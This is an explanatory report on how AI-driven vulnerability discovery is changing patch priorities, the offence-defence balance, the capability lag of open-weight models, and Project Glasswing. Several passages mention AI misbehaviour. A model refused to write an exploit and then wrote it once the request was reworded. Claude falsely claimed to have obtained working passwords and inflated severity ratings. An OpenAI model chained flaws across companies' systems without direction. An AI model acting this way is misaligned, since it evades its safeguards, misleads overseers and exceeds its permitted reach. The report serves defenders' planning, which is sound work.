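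The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) gives similar advice for whole networks. On 1 May 2026 its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", a surge of updates as AI finds more flaws, according to SQ Magazine. He urged them to start with devices at the edge of the network and work inwards, as Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns of an AI-Fuelled “Vulnerability Patch Wave”* reports. When resources are short, the NCSC also prioritises critical security equipment, according to National Technology News' *NCSC urges organisations to prepare for ‘vulnerability patch wave’*.

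It makes sense to fix internet-facing machines first, since one flaw in a gateway is often enough to let an attacker in. An organisation therefore needs to know which of its machines face the internet, and to keep checking. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* notes that agencies must identify these machines continuously, and that taking one off the internet can change its patching deadline.

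Chains change what an attacker can reach, as the OpenBSD crash showed. An internal flaw may be out of reach today and exposed tomorrow, after somebody breaks into the gateway. It is therefore better to rank each flaw by how many others an attacker would need to exploit to reach it. Flaws that require no others come first, and those that require one rank well above those that require three. Working inwards like this is best when there are few entry points. In the six-flaw example there were three, and the owner did better to fix the links behind them.

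### Leaks and sandbox escapes

If many chains need a memory leak or a sandbox escape, these flaws deserve higher priority than their severity scores suggest. The evidence that they do is indirect but fairly good. Standard protections stopped most of the exploits in ExploitGym, and attackers use leaks and escapes to get past those protections.

For a software maker, moving these flaws up the list has little downside beyond delaying other fixes. The benefit depends on how many substitutes the attacker has. Fixing nine leaks out of ten achieves almost nothing if the tenth works in the same chains. There seems to be no published trial in which a team reordered its fixes this way and then measured how many chains still worked.

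The change is therefore most promising where such flaws are already rare, or where one redesign removes a group of them, as Mozilla did with an escape route in Firefox. Elsewhere, a team could fix dozens of leaks without making an attacker's work much harder.

### Testing whether a flaw is exploitable

A defender can ask a model to try to exploit flaws instead of predicting which ones are dangerous. In Xiao and colleagues' Windows test, attempts to crash the machine cost about $105 per flaw, and attempts at full exploits cost about $750. At those rates, testing 1,000 flaws would cost about $105,000 for crashes and another $750,000 for exploits. A large software maker could afford this, but few of its customers could.

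In the same test, Microsoft's low ratings did not identify the flaws that would be hard for the model to trigger. This gives some reason to try triggering a flaw rather than guess how hard it would be.

A failed attempt to exploit a flaw is much weaker evidence than a successful one. Models sometimes achieve what they have just called impossible, and a stronger model may succeed a few months later. A missing exploit could also mean that the model refused to write one, not that the flaw can't be exploited. Cloudflare describes a case in which Mythos Preview confirmed several serious memory bugs and then refused to write a demonstration exploit, but answered differently when the request was reworded.

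Testing flaws one at a time would also miss those that are harmless alone but dangerous in combination, like the ones in OpenBSD. So it makes sense to move a flaw up the list if an exploit works, but not to move it down just because an attempt failed. The exploits are also a risk in themselves, because anyone who steals them gets working attacks on flaws that haven't been fixed.

### Removing whole classes of flaw

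A software maker that removes a whole kind of flaw no longer has to decide which flaws of that kind to fix first. Xiao and colleagues recommend moving critical components to memory-safe languages, or adding protections that block an entire exploit technique. Security Affairs' *AI speeds flaw discovery, forcing rapid updates, UK NCSC warns* reports that the NCSC wants manufacturers to do the same and to use containment technology such as CHERI, a processor design that restricts which memory each part of a program can use.

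The evidence from Android's fall in memory flaws is stronger than the evidence for any of the ranking methods. But that fall took years of writing new code in a different language, an approach that leaves most logic flaws in place. A hospital or a shop cannot rewrite its suppliers' software and can only choose what to buy next. The approach also does not help with the 10,000 flaws on this month's list.

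Removing a whole type of flaw is a poor substitute for ranking individual flaws, but it deserves part of the budget. If a team spends all its time on the most urgent flaws, it will have just as many next year. A team that finds twenty flaws of the same type in one component should at least compare the cost of replacing the component with the cost of fixing the next twenty.

### Devices that nobody can patch

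Ranking weaknesses doesn't help protect a device that will never get a patch. The NCSC advises replacing such equipment or adding other safeguards. Many servers running old versions of PHP won't get patches either. Xiao and colleagues expect industrial controls, medical devices and household gadgets to become more exposed as exploits get easier to develop, because flaws in these devices may never be fixed.

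Cheap automated persistence strengthens the case for replacing vulnerable devices. When an exploit took an expert weeks, an attacker might not have bothered with a pump controller that only a few hundred sites used. If an exploit for that controller now costs about $2,000, as each Windows exploit did, attacking it may be worthwhile.

But replacing a device can cost far more than replacing a program, and doing without the device may be dangerous. Switching off an old hospital scanner protects the network but delays patients' diagnoses. The NCSC advises installing updates by default, but it makes an exception for safety-critical systems.

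For equipment like this, isolation is usually a better first step. If the scanner is off the internet and can communicate with only one other machine, an attacker needs at least one more link in the chain to reach it. This protection works only while the other machine is secure, so that machine's flaws should be fixed sooner. The hospital also needs to set a date for replacing the scanner, because temporary safeguards tend to become permanent without one.

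## Who gains from automated search, and when

Automated search tools can help one defender and harm another, depending on whether they can fix the flaws found. A browser maker can fix hundreds of flaws in a single release, but a hospital that cannot patch its medical scanner gains nothing when someone finds the scanner's flaws faster. The effect also depends on how much searching attackers and defenders have already done.

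### Attackers first, defenders later

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, argue that the offence–defence balance can change as both sides spend more. Writers on security often treat it as a fixed ratio, such as three dollars of attack for each dollar of defence. But a wall along half a border does little good, because invaders go round it, so extending it along the whole border doubles the cost and far more than doubles the value.

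Their model of software works in a similar way. Suppose a program has *N* flaws, the attacker finds *A* of them at random, and the defender finds *D* at random and fixes them all. The chance that the defender has missed any given flaw is 1 − *D*/*N*, so the attacker can expect to hold this many zero-days:

*A* × (1 − *D*/*N*)

At first the attacker and the defender each find few flaws and seldom the same ones, so nearly everything the attacker finds is a zero-day. Later the defender has found so many that only the attacker knows about few of them. If both sides find equal numbers, the attacker's supply of zero-days grows until each side has found half of the flaws, then shrinks to zero.

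Garfinkel and Dafoe count zero-days, but an attacker who needs a chain must have a flaw for every role in it. The last column of the table extends their model to a four-link chain. It assumes that there are 100 flaws, 25 for each role, and that any flaw in one role works with any flaw in the next.

| Flaws each side finds, out of 100 | Zero-days the attacker can expect | Chance of having at least one | Chance of having one for each of four roles |
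|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 63% | 0.2% |
| 3 | 3 | 95% | 7% |
| 10 | 9 | Over 99.9% | 67% |
| 50 | 25 | Over 99.9% | 99.7% |
| 90 | 9 | Over 99.9% | 67% |
| 97 | 3 | 95% | 7% |
| 99 | 1 | 63% | 0.2% |

An attacker who needs only one flaw gains an advantage almost at once and keeps it until the defender has found nearly all the flaws. For an attacker who needs a chain, the advantage starts later and ends sooner, but it grows suddenly. When each side goes from finding three flaws to finding ten, the attacker's chance of having all the flaws needed for a chain rises from 7% to 67%, while the defender has still fixed only a tenth of the flaws.

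### Do the flaws run out?

The model assumes that the number of flaws is finite, that developers add no new ones during the search, that what one side finds doesn't affect what the other finds, and that doubling the effort doubles the flaws found until none remain. Garfinkel and Dafoe relaxed these assumptions and concluded that reasonable changes leave the basic pattern intact. But we can't tell from the pattern how long the attackers' phase lasts. If the effort needed to find the next flaw rises as steeply as it does in fuzzing, defenders may never have the resources to reach the far end of the table.

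Garfinkel and Dafoe also describe a conflict in which larger arsenals on both sides probably never start to favor the defender. A warship under missile attack can't fill the air around it with defensive missiles, because they would get in one another's way. Automated search would likewise keep favoring attackers if developers added flaws to software as fast as anybody removed them.

The defender benefits when both sides find the same flaws. If each side independently finds 50 of 100 flaws, the attacker keeps 25 zero-days. If the defender instead finds 80% of the attacker's 50, the attacker keeps ten. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggested that highly optimised tools might find the same flaws more often than people do, and the duplicate reports of 2026 suggest they were right.

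Programs seem to differ in how close they are to running out of findable flaws. According to Anthropic, Mozilla found more than ten times as many flaws in Firefox with Mythos Preview as it had with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. That suggests Firefox was still far from running out in the spring.

Results for the file-transfer program curl look quite different. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) describes how curl's maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, spent hours in May checking five "confirmed" findings from Mythos and ended up with one low-severity flaw. By November he had received 45 reports from Anthropic and analysed 34. According to Poireault, 19 of those 34 were not vulnerabilities and six were low-severity. This could mean that curl has few serious flaws left, but nine of the 34 had no verdict yet, and curl is far smaller than a browser.

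### The best case for each side

Defenders can search code before anybody else sees it. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to benefit most in the long run, because they think defenders will use models to fix bugs before new code ships. For example, suppose a program gains 50 new flaws a year, and once a year its maker finds and fixes 90% of all the flaws in it. The total just before each search settles at about 56. If the maker also catches 90% of new flaws before release, it settles at about six. The second figure is optimistic, because a tool that misses a flaw before release may well miss it again afterwards.

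The maker also has the source code, can ask the people who wrote it what they meant, and has to fix only one link to break a chain.

An attacker needs only one working chain, however many others the defender has broken. They don't have to check whether an exploit breaks somebody's payroll system, persuade a volunteer to read a report, or wait for millions of people to restart their computers. If a device never gets a patch, they can keep using a flaw for as long as the device is in service.

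Defenders' advantages are mostly in finding flaws, while attackers' are mostly in what happens after a flaw is found. So far, AI has sped up finding flaws much more than fixing them. The case that attackers gain more is therefore stronger for now, at least where both sides have equally good models.

### How far behind the open-weight models are

Attackers and defenders may not have equally good models. The strongest models are closed, so their developers can monitor and ban users, while anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards. Defenders who can use the closed models therefore have a head start until open-weight models catch up.

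In July 2026, AISI put that lag at four to seven months on hacking tests, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, it matched two open-weight models with older closed ones:

| Open-weight model | Closed model with similar results | Lag | Cost per task, open-weight | Cost per task, closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | 4 months | $6.12 | $15.17 |
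| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Opus 4.5 | 5 months | $0.28 | $12.50 |

The costs cover only tasks that both models in the pair solved every time. On AISI's simulated networks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older, at roughly $46 a run instead of $85. AISI considers the network comparison weaker evidence because it covers few networks. AISI also thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models, since it made no special effort to improve their performance.

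At the current pace, a lag of a few months makes a large difference in capability. AISI estimated in February that the length of hacking tasks models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. On the older trend, the best closed models can complete tasks about two to three times as long as models four to seven months behind them can.

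The lag also depends on the skill. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on ExploitBench when the British and American institutes tested it in July, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%. It never managed to run its own code on any of the 41 flaws. Mythos Preview, announced three months earlier, had done so on 18, so Kimi K3 was further behind at building exploits than its one full solve of The Last Ones suggests. Moonshot later released the weights, according to TechInformed.

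Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came out in October, and its weights followed in November. On AISI's newer networks, it matched Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June. AISI concludes that the gap has broadly held but openly available models have become more capable. Faisal (2026) reports in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* that the cost was about $42 per successful run and that the model refused none of the tasks.

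This seems to contradict Moonshot's statement that it reduced the model's offensive abilities before release (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, 2026). But Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company reduced the model's ability to write working exploits, and an intruder can cross much of a network without writing one. If the reduction worked, it hinders software chains more than network attacks. The reduction may not last, since anyone with the weights can train the model further.

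Attackers can also try to misuse closed models through ordinary accounts. XBOW built its Chrome chain with a model that OpenAI sells to the public. So the lag is how long it takes attackers to get these abilities without a company's safeguards, and some attackers will have some of these abilities sooner.

### What Project Glasswing has achieved

Anthropic started Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 to use this head start for fixing vulnerabilities. The company gave about 50 partners access to Mythos Preview and withheld the model from the public. Carlini and colleagues argued that attackers could gain the advantage in the short term "if frontier labs aren't careful about how they release these models".

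Anthropic widened the scheme in June (Davison, 2026, *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach*). The expansion added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, in fields such as power, water and healthcare, according to Plushcap's *Expanding Project Glasswing*. By October Anthropic had merged the scheme with a separate programme for vetted security professionals and created three tiers of access (Todd, *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*).

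After the first month, Anthropic said the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their software. Cloudflare alone had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical, and its team thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers. Outsiders can't check most of this, because companies often fix their own software without saying who found the flaw.

They can see more of what happens to open-source software, which Anthropic scans itself. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count, which on 2 November stood as follows:

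| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates from Anthropic's models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Fixed, as far as Anthropic knows | 629 |

Garrity counts 217 fixes, far fewer than 629, in VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). KIberblick compared the two counts and found that 217 is the number marked "fixed" in Anthropic's ledger of individual findings. The 629 includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied to Anthropic. The larger count better measures what Glasswing has done for open-source software, but it covers only about one report in eight.

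Even if all 629 fixes came in the seven months after the launch, that is 90 a month, and the other 4,458 reports would take four years at that pace. Open-weight models will catch up sooner than that. However, Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an outside review, so some will need no fix, and many arrived only in the autumn. Anthropic said in May that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, so the delay seems to come mainly from the number of reports waiting to be handled.

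Fixes come much faster when the people who receive the findings own the code and have staff to fix it. Companies used an Anthropic product with the weaker Opus 4.7 model to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to these companies repairing their own software, whereas open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers. Checking reports before sending them may also help. KIberblick, which runs a small AI search, checks every finding first and says maintainers have fixed 80% of the 120 flaws it reported.

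Volunteers also have to cope with inflated ratings. KIberblick reports that VulnCheck cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of findings high or critical, while maintainers put the share at 51.3%. The outside firms' 94.2% success rate covers only the findings they reviewed, and it counts duplicates and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix. VulnCheck found 1,654 duplicates among the 7,349 findings in the ledger, up from two in September, though much of that increase may come from record-keeping.

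In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier complained that Anthropic was asking for trust while almost none of the flaws had patches. He also denied that Mythos is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. Cloudflare's experience partly supports him, because other models found many of the same bugs there. But Mythos leads at building exploits on ExploitBench, where a program checks the results, and that is a better reason to restrict it than its ability to find vulnerabilities.

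### What attackers have done with AI so far

Most of the AI-assisted attacks that companies and governments have described are familiar crimes done faster. In July 2025 the Ukrainian government's computer emergency team reported malware, sent in phishing emails, that used a language model to write its commands. The next month Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude to help steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms.

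In November 2025 Anthropic described a larger operation, in which a group it believed worked for the Chinese state used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and got into a few of them. Claude did most of the work, but the group relied largely on ready-made hacking tools, and Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work. Google's 2026 account of attackers using AI agents was also about attacks on networks.

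The closest documented case of attackers using AI tools to chain flaws is the break-in at 24 firewalls after the PHP emergency. But those attackers started from public flaws, and it is unclear how much of the work the models did. No attacker was directing the OpenAI model that chained flaws across two companies' systems.

There is no good public example of criminals or spies using AI to find several unknown flaws and join them into a chain. This is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened. AI companies can see misuse only on their own services, so they can't observe a group that runs a downloaded model on its own computers. Investigators may also recover an exploit without being able to tell who or what wrote it.

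Many attackers also don't need to chain vulnerabilities. Anthropic describes a criminal who took over a bank customer's email account, made fake phone calls and nearly completed a $1.5 million transfer before Mythos Preview helped the bank stop it. Anthropic mentions no software exploit in the attack.

Garrity of VulnCheck traced 442 public vulnerability records to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited only two of the flaws, which he takes as a sign that the danger is smaller than Anthropic suggested. But a defender found these flaws first, so if Glasswing works, few of them should ever appear in attacks. The count doesn't measure how often attackers exploit flaws they find with their own models. The sample is also too small to show that attackers exploit these flaws less often than others, because two in 442 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.6%, and attackers exploit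 only a few per cent of all published flaws.

### Which defenders gain and which lose

In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, a flaw is harmless once the defender has found it. This is roughly true for a device that installs every fix immediately. If a device never gets fixes, attackers can use both the flaws they find and those that defenders find and publish.

| Flaws each side finds, out of 100 | Usable against a device that gets every fix at once | Usable against a device that never gets a fix |
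|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 19 |
| 50 | 25 | 75 |
| 90 | 9 | 99 |

The second device never reaches the phase that favours defenders, and it becomes worse off when defenders elsewhere search for vulnerabilities. Most organisations fall somewhere between the two columns.

Cloud companies are well placed to gain from automated search. When Cloudflare fixes a program that runs on its own servers, it doesn't have to wait for anybody else to install the fix. Browser makers are nearly as well placed, because they have their own code, large security teams and automatic updates. They may still have a difficult few years, because their software has many flaws left to find, and attackers want those flaws more than almost any others.

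Volunteer projects get the searching for free, but their maintainers have to spend time handling the reports. Some have asked Anthropic to slow down. Since 26 October, curl has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only as public posts, because of what it calls an "avalanche" of reports. This saves its maintainers work, and secrecy is less useful when several people are finding the same flaws. But attackers can now read about these flaws before a fix exists, and they might need one to complete a chain.

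A business that buys all its software depends on its suppliers for security fixes. A small firm that uses cloud services and lets its laptops update themselves could become safer without doing anything. A larger firm that runs its own remote-access gateway and patches it once a quarter will probably be worse off, because attackers can build an exploit from a published patch long before the firm installs that patch.

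Hospitals, water companies and factories with old equipment are closest to the second column. Glasswing now includes some organisations in these fields, which should help them find flaws in their own systems. But finding a flaw does little for a hospital if the manufacturer stopped supporting its scanner years ago.
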